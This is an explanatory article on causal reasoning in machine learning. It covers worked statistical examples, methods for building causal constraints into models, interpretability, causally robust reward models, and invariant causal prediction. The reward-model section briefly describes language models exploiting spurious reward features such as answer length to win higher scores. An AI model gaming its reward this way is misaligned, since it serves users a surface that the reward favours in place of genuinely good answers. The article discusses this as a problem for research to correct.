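# Causal structure in machine learning, and what explanations of predictions reveal

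## What does it mean for a prediction to rest on causes?

Machine learning builds predictive programs by fitting them to past cases instead of writing out rules. Such a program may use a scan to estimate whether a patient has pneumonia, or a loan application to estimate whether the borrower will default. It works with whatever patterns the past cases contain. Some of those patterns come from causes of the outcome, and others from its effects or from circumstances that happened to accompany it at the time and place the data came from.

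Two lines of research deal with the difference. One tries to get models to rely on causal relations, mostly in the hope that these will still hold when conditions change. The other, called explainable AI or interpretability, develops tools that report which inputs or internal parts of a model determined a prediction. Researchers in both talk about causes, but they often mean causes of different things.

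### Prediction

In supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, a developer has pairs of inputs x and known answers y, and looks for a function f that turns x into a good estimate of y. The function has adjustable numbers, collectively written θ. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation, chooses θ to minimise the average error on the pooled examples. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) lists the conditions under which a low error on the examples carries over to new cases, none of which involves causes: there must be enough examples, the family of functions must not be too flexible, and the new cases must come independently from the same distribution as the old ones.

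A prediction need not rest on causes if prediction is the only goal. In an example from *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021), the number of storks in a European country is a reasonable predictor of its human birth rate. Stork counts could therefore help estimate a missing birth rate. But importing storks would not raise the birth rate, and it would make stork counts unreliable as a predictor because the conditions that produced the correlation would no longer hold.

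### The causal vocabulary

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and independent noise. For example, a river's level might be computed from recent rainfall and noise. Researchers write each equation as an assignment, X := f(direct causes of X, noise), because changing X doesn't change its causes. Pumping the river dry has no effect on the rainfall. Drawing an arrow from every direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph.

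An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets a variable X to a value x from outside. In the model, the constant x replaces the equation for X, which removes all arrows into X. Schölkopf and colleagues remark that closing umbrellas does not stop the rain, even though seeing open umbrellas suggests it. X has a causal effect on Y if there are two values of X that, when set by intervention, give different distributions of Y.

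A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Countries that eat more chocolate per head win more Nobel prizes per head, and wealth plausibly increases both. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give a clearer example, using invented data on two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with a trait. Gene A causes the trait, while gene B only shares a cause with it. Either gene can be used to predict the trait, but knocking out A reduces the trait and knocking out B has no effect on it. The correlations alone are not enough to tell which gene is the cause.

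If Z is the only confounder of X and Y, and somebody has measured it, the difference between seeing and doing comes down to one factor:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z)

Both sums run over the values z of the confounder. In the first line, observing x also gives information about Z. In the second, somebody has set X by hand, so X gives no information about Z, and Z keeps its ordinary distribution. The second formula estimates an effect from passive data alone, but only if the graph is right. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, points out that no set of observations on X, Y and Z could refute the assumptions in this three-variable graph. The assumptions therefore have to come from a source other than those observations.

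A *collider* is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed can make its causes correlate. For example, rain and a sprinkler can both wet a lawn. Once we know the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely, even if the sprinkler runs on a timer regardless of the weather.

A *suppressor* is an input that helps prediction by removing noise from another input, and it may be unrelated to the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model can use the patient's age to determine more accurately whether a given pressure is high.

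### Three levels of question

Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this formalism, sorts questions into three levels. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate each level with a question about heart failure.

| Level | Question about heart failure | What an answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | How likely is it, given this patient's blood pressure and other measurements? | Passive observations |
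| Intervention (doing) | How would the probability change if a doctor persuaded the patient to exercise? | An experiment, or observations plus causal assumptions |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | Would this patient have escaped it by starting to exercise a year earlier? | A structural causal model, or some of its properties |

The third level differs from the second because it uses information about the individual from what has already happened. Suppose that Y := 3X + U, where U is noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that someone observes X = 2 and Y = 6.5. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen compute what Y would have been had X been 1 in three steps. They first solve 6.5 = 3 · 2 + U to find that U was 0.5. They then replace X by 1. Finally, they run the equations again with the same noise, which gives Y = 3.5. The interventional question is what Y will be if somebody sets X to 1 in a new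 case. Its answer is a spread of values around 3, because the noise in the new case is unknown. Some statisticians distrust counterfactual claims about a patient because nobody can rerun history to check them.

Pearl's central point is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, and no amount of passive data makes up for the lack of it. He placed deep learning on the first level, alongside textbook curve-fitting, and held that a better training objective would not move it to a higher level as long as the objective refers only to the observed data. A table in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still places supervised and unsupervised learning on the first level. It places multi-armed bandits, programs that try out actions and learn from the rewards, on the second.

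The levels classify the information that goes into a model and reveal little about the model itself. A neural network fitted to the records of a randomised trial estimates the effect of an intervention, because the people who ran the trial intervened. If the same network is fitted to ordinary hospital records, it estimates an association, and interpreting that as anything more requires assumptions about how the records came about.

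### Breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, have an example small enough to work through completely. A clinic measures a patient's blood glucose to find out whether the patient has diabetes. The doctor has asked the patient to skip breakfast, and the patient has eaten anyway. The reading follows

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate eaten, in grams (mean 60, standard deviation 25), Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise (the probability of diabetes is 0.15), and U is noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. C, Y and U are independent of one another. The graph is C → G ← Y, so the glucose reading is a collider: breakfast and diabetes both push it up, and neither has any influence on the other.

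The best linear predictor of Y from the reading alone has a slope equal to the covariance of G and Y divided by the variance of G. The variance of Y is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, so the covariance is 40 × 0.1275 = 5.1. The variance of G is the sum of 0.4² × 25² = 100 from breakfast, 40² × 0.1275 = 204 from diabetes and 10² = 100 from noise, or 404 in total. The slope is therefore 5.1 / 404, or about 0.0126 per unit of glucose. The predictor's R-squared, the share of the variance of Y it accounts for, is 5.1² / (404 × 0.1275), or about 0.50.

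Now let the predictor see C as well. The useful move is to subtract breakfast's contribution from the reading:

G − 0.4C = 85 + 40Y + U

This corrected reading still has covariance 5.1 with Y, but its variance is only 304, because the 100 from breakfast has gone. C is independent both of the corrected reading and of Y, so once the correction is in place C has nothing more to offer, and the best linear predictor uses the corrected reading with slope 5.1 / 304 ≈ 0.0168. Multiplying out gives

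predicted Y = −1.377 + 0.0168G − 0.0067C

with an R-squared of 5.1² / (304 × 0.1275), about 0.67. Knowing what the patient had for breakfast raises it from 0.50 to 0.67, though breakfast in this model has no effect on diabetes and no correlation with it either.

The minus sign in front of C reflects that carbohydrate offers another explanation for a high reading, as in the sprinkler example, not that eating it improves health. Suppose two patients both have a reading of 125, but one ate 20 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast and the other ate 100. The predictor gives the first about 0.59 and the second about 0.05, because the larger breakfast is enough to explain the reading and the smaller one is not.

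Nor is the linear form to blame. Martin and Haufe derive the exact probability of diabetes, which is an S-shaped function of 0.4 × (G − 0.4C − 109), approximately. It contains the same corrected reading. For the two patients it gives about 0.96 and less than one in ten thousand, so the exact answer leans on breakfast even harder. (The paper's own target is the Shapley value, a popular way of scoring inputs, which gives breakfast a negative score here.)

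If everyone were made to fast, do(C = 0), or the meter were altered to always show 90, do(G = 90), 15 per cent of patients would still have diabetes. Neither input is a cause of diabetes: G is an effect of it, and C is a suppressor. A predictor restricted to causes of diabetes would therefore have no inputs and would have to predict 0.15 for every patient, with an R-squared of zero. Good prediction can thus require inputs that are not causes, and this is usual in diagnosis, where the measurements are mostly effects of the disease.

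A predictor that uses a non-causal input can also remain accurate when conditions change. Suppose the clinic begins enforcing fasting, and the patients' average reading falls from 115 to 91. The one-input predictor, which was fitted to data that included patients who had eaten breakfast, now gives an average estimate of about −0.15, when the true rate is 0.15. The two-input predictor still averages exactly 0.15 because it corrects for breakfast. In this case, knowing how the reading is produced is more useful than a rule that allows only causes as inputs.

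Haufe and colleagues give an even simpler example. Let X₁ = Y − X₂, with X₂ independent of Y. The sum X₁ + X₂ recovers Y perfectly, so the best linear model puts a weight of 1 on each input. Yet the model's output is statistically independent of X₂, because the weight on X₂ only cancels the −X₂ term in X₁. Whether such a model "uses" X₂ depends on how we define "use".

### The world and the program

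Suppose the clinic installs the two-input predictor. There are then two causal systems: the world that produced the data, where breakfast and diabetes raise glucose, and the program, which turns two numbers into an estimate. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, distinguishes the world's structural causal model from the model's. In the program, G and C are both causes of the output because changing either number changes the estimate. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate this claim from any claim about the world, where the predicted attribute may well cause the features. They even use different symbols for an object's true feature and the corresponding number the algorithm receives.

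The separate symbols matter when we ask what ten more grams of carbohydrate would do. If a clerk types a value of C that is ten too high and leaves the reading unchanged, the estimate falls by 0.067. If the patient actually eats ten more grams, the reading rises by 4, which raises the estimate by 0.067, but the higher value of C lowers it by the same amount, so the estimate does not change. The patient's diabetes is the same in both cases. "The effect of C" can therefore mean the effect of a typed number on the output, of a meal on the output, or of a meal on the disease, and the coefficient −0.0067 measures only the first.

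Whether the relevant causes are in the program or in the world depends on who is asking. An auditor checking whether a lending program reacts to an applicant's postcode needs to understand the program. Janzing and colleagues argue that the only causal knowledge this requires is that the inputs cause the output. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know about causes in the world, and the program's behaviour can be misleading about those. Haufe and colleagues note that treating a symptom of a genetic condition may well change a model's output without affecting the condition. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observe that explanation tools describe the model by default, but that the terms used with them, such as "reasons" and "decision factors", lead people to infer causes in the world.

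The program is also much easier to experiment on. An engineer can restore exactly the same state, change one number and run it again. This tests a counterfactual with everything else equal, which is impossible with a patient.

### What "parameters" can mean

People who ask which parameters determined a prediction may mean different things. A doctor probably means the input variables (the glucose reading and the breakfast). A machine-learning engineer means the learned numbers θ, also called weights, which in the clinic's predictor are −1.377, 0.0168 and −0.0067. The weights stay the same for every patient once training is over, so on their own they cannot explain why two patients get different predictions.

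The program also computes internal values on the way from input to output. For the patient with a reading of 125 and 20 grams of carbohydrate, the predictor forms 0.0168 × 125 ≈ 2.10 and −0.0067 × 20 ≈ −0.13, and adds them to −1.377 to get 0.59. A neural network does this many times. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write it as a chain in which the input is layer zero, each later layer applies its weights to the previous layer's values, and the last layer is the output. The values in between, which researchers call activations, change with every input even though the weights do not.

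A prediction also depends on the training examples, because they determine the model's weights. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) writes a prediction as Model(X; θ(training data)), where θ denotes the weights, and notes that individual weights often mean little to a human reader. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sorts attribution methods by whether they score input features, training examples or model components such as single neurons.

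Pearl's levels also apply inside the network. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a language model that refuses some requests. Finding activations that predict refusal is an association. Overwriting those activations and watching the refusal rate change is an intervention. Asking what change would have produced a refusal on one particular prompt is a counterfactual. They complain that interpretability papers often report associations in the language of interventions or counterfactuals.

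Even complete knowledge of a model's internals does not determine the causal structure of the world. Anyone can read all three weights of the clinic's predictor, but the weight of −0.0067 on carbohydrate would fit just as well in a world where breakfast had no influence on glucose and did protect against diabetes. Distinguishing that world from the one Martin and Haufe describe requires knowing how the data came about.

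## How can known causal relations be built into a model?

Sometimes a developer knows part of how the data came about, for example that breakfast has no influence on diabetes, or that the text of a review influences its readers' votes and not the reverse. Several methods turn such knowledge into a restriction on the model. Some restrict which inputs the model uses or how strongly its output depends on them, and others restrict its internal values. All of them can enforce a false belief as easily as a true one, and even a true causal statement can be the wrong restriction for a predictor.

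### Leaving inputs out

The simplest method is to delete an input before training, which requires knowing only that the input should not matter. Changing that input then cannot change the output, because the program never reads it. But the remaining inputs may still carry the same information. A lending program trained without postcodes, for example, can often infer the neighbourhood from the rest of the application.

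In Martin and Haufe's clinic example, the predictor used a glucose reading (G) and the carbohydrate eaten at breakfast (C) to estimate whether a patient has diabetes (Y). Breakfast does not cause diabetes, so a developer might force the weight on C to zero. The best weight on G then falls from 0.0168 to 0.0126, and R-squared falls from 0.67 to 0.50. For the two patients with a reading of 125, one after 20 grams of carbohydrate and one after 100, the estimates change from 0.59 and 0.05, respectively, to 0.28 for both.

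A good predictor of Y may need C even if C does not cause Y. The lack of a causal effect means only that intervening on C does not change the distribution of Y, so P(Y | do(C = c)) is the same for every c. A predictor instead estimates P(Y | G, C), and because G is a collider, C becomes informative about Y once we know G. C would be useless only if Y were independent of C given G, and the lack of an arrow from C to Y does not ensure that.

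Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning*, give the general rule. To predict Y, it is enough to know its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. This set is the *Markov blanket* of Y, and given the blanket, Y is independent of everything else. In the clinic, G belongs to the blanket as an effect of diabetes and C as another cause of G. Somebody who knows the graph can safely delete whatever lies outside, such as the price of the breakfast, if price matters only through what the patient eats. (Moraffah and colleagues call the whole blanket "causal features", although intervening on G or C would do nothing to Y.)

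The step is valid in the common case where the inputs include all direct causes of Y and none of its effects, and there is no hidden confounder. An input without an arrow into Y then adds no information about Y once the other inputs are known. Forecasting from a full record of the present comes close to this case, since the future does not affect the present.

### Fixing the direction of an effect

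A milder restriction keeps the input and fixes only the direction of its influence. The developer can require that the output never fall when glucose rises and the other inputs stay the same, which means ∂f/∂G ≥ 0. In a linear model, the weight on glucose must then be zero or positive. A program that builds decision trees can enforce the requirement by rejecting any split that would make the output fall as glucose rises. Such a constraint holds for every possible input, including inputs unlike any in the training data.

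The developer has to know the direction of the predictive relation given the other inputs, which is easily confused with the direction of the causal effect. Suppose someone at the clinic reasons that carbohydrate never protects against diabetes, and therefore requires the weight on C to be at least zero. The best unconstrained weight is −0.0067, so the constrained fit sets the weight to exactly zero and R-squared returns to 0.50. The two directions coincide if the inputs are the direct causes of the outcome and there is no hidden confounder.

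Sometimes a model needs the sign of the causal effect even when the data show the opposite association. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) recall a model for pneumonia patients that associated asthma with a lower risk of readmission to hospital. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals in the data had given asthma patients better care. The negative weight on asthma described the records correctly, but it would have been dangerous in a program that decides who gets care first. Forbidding a negative weight would have removed that danger, but in a linear model the weight would have been set to zero, and the program would still have missed the extra risk.

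### Penalising sensitivity to an input

Ross and colleagues also introduced a softer form of exclusion. They call a model "right for the right reasons" if its implicit rules generalise well and agree with what experts know. An expert marks inputs that should be irrelevant, setting A = 1 for input d of example n, and training minimises

loss = −Σ y log ŷ + λ₁ Σ (A · ∂(Σ log ŷ)/∂x)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term is the usual prediction error, with ŷ the predicted probability of each class. The second adds up the squared derivatives of the log probabilities with respect to the marked inputs, so the loss increases when the predictions are sensitive to those inputs. The third keeps the weights small. Inputs are marked separately for each example, so an expert can rule out a corner of one image and allow the model to use the same corner in another.

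In their clearest test, the team added a small grey patch to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The shade of the patch revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A standard network got 99.6 per cent of the training images right and 55 per cent of the test images. With the patches marked, it got about 96 per cent of the test images right, as the same network did on ordinary digits.

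Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty to deletion because expert marks may be imprecise. However, someone has to choose the penalty's strength, λ₁. The usual method, comparing accuracy on held-out data, fails if those data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the error term and the penalty are about equally large. When λ₁ was far higher than that, their model did no better than guessing.

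For the clinic's linear predictor, the derivative with respect to C is just the weight on C, so we can calculate the whole effect. Adding λ times the square of that weight to the mean squared error gives

| λ | Weight on G | Weight on C | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0168 | −0.0067 | 0.67 |
| 625 | 0.0144 | −0.0029 | 0.62 |
| very large | 0.0126 | 0 | 0.50 |

Every increase in λ makes the predictor worse, because the belief behind the penalty is wrong for this set of inputs.

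Falasca and Zanna (2026), in *Physics constraints and response validation in discrete-time reduced-order modeling*, use the same idea where it fits better. They train networks to imitate turbulent systems such as the atmosphere. The network f takes the state x at time t, a list of n numbers, and predicts the state one step later. A graph lists which variables directly influence which others over one step, and S is the set of pairs (k, j) for which j has no direct influence on k. The loss is

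mean squared error + λ Σ (∂fₖ/∂xⱼ)², summed over the pairs in S

If the state is complete enough for the next step to depend on nothing earlier, the absence of an arrow really does mean that the derivative should be zero. But Falasca and Zanna have to estimate the graph from data, and may wrongly place a real link in S. The squared penalty is hardest on exactly such links. Its pull towards zero is 2λ times the derivative, so the stronger the real influence, the harder the penalty works against it. For these cases they propose a capped version:

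λ Σ min((∂fₖ/∂xⱼ)², γ)

Once the squared derivative exceeds γ, the penalty is constant, so training depends only on the prediction error. In the clinic example with λ = 625, the uncapped penalty holds the weight on C at −0.0029. If the cap starts at a slope of 0.002 (γ = 0.000004), the weight passes the cap before it reaches −0.0029 and continues to −0.0067, its value without any penalty.

Falasca and Zanna tested the capped penalty on a simplified model of the atmosphere with 20 variables. Their estimated graph missed two real links and included a false one. The network trained with this graph still predicted the response to a strong disturbance better than a network with only physical constraints. The improvement was clear for the variance and slight for the mean. They left the causal penalty out when they used a real climate record, because its 792 months were too few to identify the links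 reliably.

The cap means trusting the data over the graph when they contradict it strongly enough. This is sensible when the graph is uncertain and the data are representative. It would defeat the purpose with the grey patches, because a patch's shade is the sort of strong relation that would exceed the cap. The cap also doesn't protect a real link that is too weak to reach it.

### Counterfactual copies and counterfactual invariance

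Derivative penalties constrain how a model's output changes when someone edits a recorded input, not how it changes when a patient eats more. With the weight on C at zero, eating ten more grams of carbohydrate still raises the reading by 4 and the estimate by 0.05. In the original predictor, the higher C cancels this increase, so the output does not depend on how much carbohydrate the patient eats at breakfast.

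Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define this second kind of insensitivity in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let Z be something that should not influence the prediction, and let X(z) be the inputs as they would have been if Z had equaled z and all else had been the same. They call a predictor f *counterfactually invariant* if changing Z from any value z to any other value z′ does not change its output, so f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)). Such a predictor may use only the part of X that Z does not affect, which in the clinic is the corrected reading G − 0.4C.

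Counterfactual data augmentation is a direct way to do this. The developer copies training examples, changes Z in the copies, for instance by replacing male names with female ones, and keeps the old labels. The developer then either adds the copies to the training data or penalises any difference between the predictions for an original and its copy. This requires knowing what else changes along with Z. If a clinic patient had eaten 100 grams instead of 20, the reading would have been 157 instead of 125, and the original predictor gives 0.59 for both versions. A developer who changed C but forgot to change G would train the predictor to ignore C, which would reduce accuracy as described above.

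Such copies are often hard to produce. For example, it is difficult to write a general method that changes only a document's sentiment, and Veitch and colleagues add that models may not generalise well from edited text. For images, a generative program can make the copies. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, use one for testing, not training. They deliberately biased classifiers for fluid around the lungs to different degrees, then tested them on 16 generated versions of each chest X-ray, varying the patient's sex and age. Over three runs, ordinary test loss reflected an average of 6.33 of the nine increases in bias, while loss averaged over the generated images reflected 8.66. They caution that the second measure depends on the causal validity of the image generator.

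Veitch and colleagues propose a method that needs no copies, but the data must include a measurement of Z. A counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy a certain statistical independence in ordinary data, and training can penalise departures from it. The causal graph determines which independence is required.

| How the data arise | Example | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | Predict a film's star rating from the review; Z is the genre | f(X) independent of Z given Y |
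| Input causes label; Z and Y share a hidden cause | Predict "helpful" votes from the review; Z is its sentiment | f(X) independent of Z |
| Input causes label; the sample was selected on Z and Y | The same, but with only some of the reviews collected | f(X) independent of Z given Y, if the correlation of Z and Y is purely spurious |

The reason is the path that connects Z to the part of the input Z does not affect. When the label causes the input, this path runs through Y. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer writes enthusiastic words, and enthusiasm may be associated with certain genres. Holding Y fixed blocks the path. When the input causes the label, the text and the hidden cause both affect Y, so Y is a collider. The path is already closed, and holding Y fixed would open it.

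The clinic belongs to the first row, since diabetes causes the reading. Suppose that many diabetic patients have learned to eat small breakfasts, so that 25 per cent of small-breakfast patients have diabetes but only 5 per cent of large-breakfast patients do. The corrected reading averages 85 in healthy patients and 125 in diabetic ones, whatever they ate. It therefore averages 95 across all small-breakfast patients and 87 across all large-breakfast patients. A penalty on the difference between these two groups pushes the model to give up part of a genuine sign of disease. If the penalty instead compares the breakfast groups separately among healthy patients and among diabetic patients, it is zero, as it should be.

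To measure the departure, Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. For yes-or-no variables, the two penalties are

marginal: MMD( P(f(X) | Z=0), P(f(X) | Z=1) )

conditional: Σ MMD( P(f(X) | Z=0, Y=y), P(f(X) | Z=1, Y=y) ), summed over y = 0 and 1

They tested both penalties on Amazon reviews with BERT, a language model that they trained further for each task. In one test, the model predicted the review score, which is a cause of the text, and they altered the words "the" and "a" to indicate the value of an artificial Z. Undoing the alteration changed the predicted label in 1.4 per cent of cases under the conditional penalty. The lowest figure under the marginal penalty was 2.8 per cent, and low figures under that penalty came with very low accuracy. In another task where the label causes the text, with sentiment as Z, models trained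 with the marginal penalty were more sensitive to swapped adjectives than models trained without a penalty.

If the graph is right, an invariant predictor comes with a guarantee about new data. The guarantee assumes that the causal relations and the overall frequency of each label stay the same, and that only the hidden cause or the selection changes. When the label causes the input, the invariant predictor with the lowest loss on the training distribution then also has the lowest loss among invariant predictors on the new one. When the input causes the label, the proof needs further assumptions, such as a purely spurious correlation and, with a hidden cause, effects that add up without interacting. The guarantee covers only predictors that are actually invariant. A penalty of zero is necessary for invariance but not sufficient, because the penalty compares distributions, while invariance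 concerns each individual case. Invariance can also discard useful information. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write in more detail, which helps readers, but an invariant predictor cannot use that detail because it comes from the sentiment.

### Training the internal values

The methods so far do not constrain how a network arrives at its output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training, which constrains the intermediate steps as well as the output. This requires much more knowledge, because the user must supply a causal model that computes the right answer through named intermediate variables and choose which neurons represent each variable.

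A training step uses two inputs, a base and a source. The program runs the network on the source and records the values of the neurons that represent one variable in the causal model. It then runs the network on the base, but overwrites those neurons with the recorded values. It makes the same swap in the causal model and trains the network to match the causal model's output.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that reports whether two statements are both true. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false. There are two hidden units,

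h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and the output is h₁ + h₂ − 1, where a positive number means "true". This network is right on all four possible inputs. In the causal model, V₁ holds the truth of the first statement and V₂ that of the second, and h₁ and h₂ are supposed to stand for them.

In one swap, the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, false). The source gives h₁ = 0.45 and the base gives h₂ = 0.5, so the output after the swap is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, or "false". In the causal model, the source gives V₁ = true and the base gives V₂ = true, so the answer is "true". The update therefore raises the network's output. The weights of 0.45 and 0.5 rise to 0.5012 and 0.5512, and the constant rises from −1 to −0.9488. The weights on the two hidden units in the sum rise from 1 to 1.0231 and 1.0256. The same swap then gives about +0.13, or "true". The network's output matched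 the causal model's on 26 of the 32 possible swaps before the update and on all 32 afterwards. Ordinary examples could not have exposed the fault, because no input produces h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.5 together.

If the loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, every such swap has the same effect in the network as in the causal model. The causal model is then an accurate summary of the network, called a *causal abstraction*. In practice, the effects match for only some swaps, and researchers report that share.

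In one of Geiger and colleagues' experiments, each image held four handwritten digits, and the top left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The test used digits in positions where they had never appeared in training. A standard network got none of these right, and one with interchange training got 93.9 per cent. Much of that gain depended on the added knowledge that all four positions hold the same kind of thing, so values can be swapped between them. Without such swaps, the score was 0.09 per cent. Augmentation with recombined images did nearly as well as interchange training with swaps, at 90.9 per cent. In a task on logical relations between sentences, a network trained with augmentation answered perfectly even though its internals agreed poorly with the causal model.

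Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, used the method to predict blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes during the two hours after breakfast. Here breakfast is a cause of the glucose level being predicted. They used an established simulator of glucose and insulin as the causal model, after removing some terms to eliminate loops. The network had one module for each of the model's 13 variables. Interchange training lowered the error at all four time points, most clearly at 30 and 45 minutes. But the patients were also simulated, so the causal model was nearly correct by construction. Esponera and Cinà warn that training with a wrong causal model will align the network with that model.

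### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models often train a second program, a reward model, on human judgements of which of two answers is better, and then use its scores to train the language model. People tend to prefer accurate, relevant answers, but in the data these also tend to be longer or more neatly formatted. If the reward model relies on length, the language model learns to give long-winded answers.

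*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that starts from a simple graph. In this graph, an answer has causal attributes, such as factuality, and spurious ones, such as length, and its true quality depends only on the question and the causal attributes. The developer does not have to list the spurious attributes. A language model identifies the causal attributes for each question and rewrites answers to make one of these attributes better or worse, which produces pairs in which the better answer is known. Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties, because neither answer is useful for that question and a difference in length should not affect the score.

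With Δ for the difference between the two scores and σ for the function that turns it into a probability of winning, the loss is

−Σ log σ(Δ) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The first sum runs over pairs with a winner and rewards a large lead. The second runs over the ties and is smallest when Δ = 0.

On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with plain training and with RRM, an earlier augmentation method. These are the percentages for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B that read both answers together:

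| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Crome had a higher average score than RRM in all six comparisons, which covered three base models and two types of reward model. The gains came mainly from safety and reasoning. Crome scored lower than RRM on ordinary chat in five comparisons and on hard chat in three. On reWordBench, which rewrites the test items without changing their meaning, it did better on 21 of 23 kinds of rewriting. Its accuracy still fell by 19.8 per cent relative to the original test, against 21.5 per cent for RRM, so it was nearly as sensitive to rewriting.

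Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised setting, the error grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that rewrites are perfect and that spurious attributes are not effects of the causal ones. Real rewrites break the second assumption because a clearer answer is often longer, and the method includes the ties with unrelated questions partly to correct for this. The causal knowledge comes from a language model's judgement of what makes an answer good. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash in that role with the weaker Gemma-3-27B lowered the average from 87.8 to 85.2.

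Two methods from 2026 work on the model's representations instead of the training pairs. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the representation of an answer into causal and non-causal factors and requires the reward to be insensitive to the non-causal ones. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, object that Crome never measures how well an answer serves the intent of the question. They train a decoder to reconstruct the question's internal representation from the answer, and set up the training so that a large reconstruction error lowers the reward. With Gemma-2-9B, their method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2 to 86.8 per cent. Because the training data and starting point differ from Crome's, the two results do not show which method is better.

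The decoder ranked an original answer above a stylistic rewrite in 87.7 per cent of cases, but was near chance at distinguishing the answers people chose from those they rejected. It therefore measures whether an answer is on topic, but is a poor measure of whether it is good. Lu and colleagues also had to switch the term off for some pairs, because a proper refusal of a harmful request can look off-topic next to an answer that complies.

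## Can a model learn from data which relations are causal?

All the methods above need somebody to supply the causal knowledge. Often nobody has it, so developers would like to learn it from data. A single dataset is usually not enough, but several datasets collected under different conditions sometimes are.

### One dataset, two explanations

Two models that disagree about which variable is the cause can still produce the same distribution of data, in which case they are called *observationally equivalent*. For example, suppose that all variables are normally distributed with mean 0. In one model, X has variance 1 and causes Y, with Y = 0.8X + independent noise of variance 0.36. In the other, Y has variance 1 and causes X, with X = 0.8Y + independent noise of the same variance. In both models, X and Y each have variance 1, because 0.8² + 0.36 = 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The means,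 variances and covariance determine the joint distribution here, so more observations of X and Y can't show which model is correct.

The models make different predictions about interventions. Setting X to 1 moves the mean of Y to 0.8 if X causes Y, but leaves it at 0 if Y causes X.

Extra assumptions can sometimes identify the causal direction. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) mention non-normal noise and curved relations as clues to the direction within a single dataset. These clues work only if the true relation has the assumed form, and this example contains neither.

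### What a second environment adds

Suppose we also have data from a second *environment*, a source such as a different hospital where the distribution may differ. The variance of X there is 4 instead of 1. If X causes Y, X varies more. If Y causes X, the variance of the noise in X has risen from 0.36 to 3.36.

| | X causes Y: old | X causes Y: new | Y causes X: old | Y causes X: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
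| Variance of X | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Variance of Y | 1 | 2.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Slope of Y on X | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Variance of Y left unexplained | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.84 |

The slope of Y on X is their covariance divided by the variance of X. It stays at 0.8 if X causes Y and falls to 0.2 if Y causes X. Changing a cause does not change the equation that relates it to its effect, so a prediction from cause to effect still holds. A prediction from effect to cause depends on that equation, the distribution of the cause and the amount of noise, so it can change when any of them does.

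This argument assumes that the change did not alter Y's own equation, a causal fact we cannot learn from the table. If X causes Y but a treatment at the new hospital weakens the effect from 0.8 to 0.2, the slope also falls to 0.2, and we would wrongly conclude that X is not a cause. All the methods below rely on some version of this assumption.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure called invariant causal prediction (ICP). It takes data from two or more environments and does the following:

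1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, test whether Y depends on that subset in the same way in all environments. In the linear version, the coefficients and the distribution of the prediction errors must match.
2. Keep every subset that passes.
3. Report the inputs that appear in all of the subsets kept.

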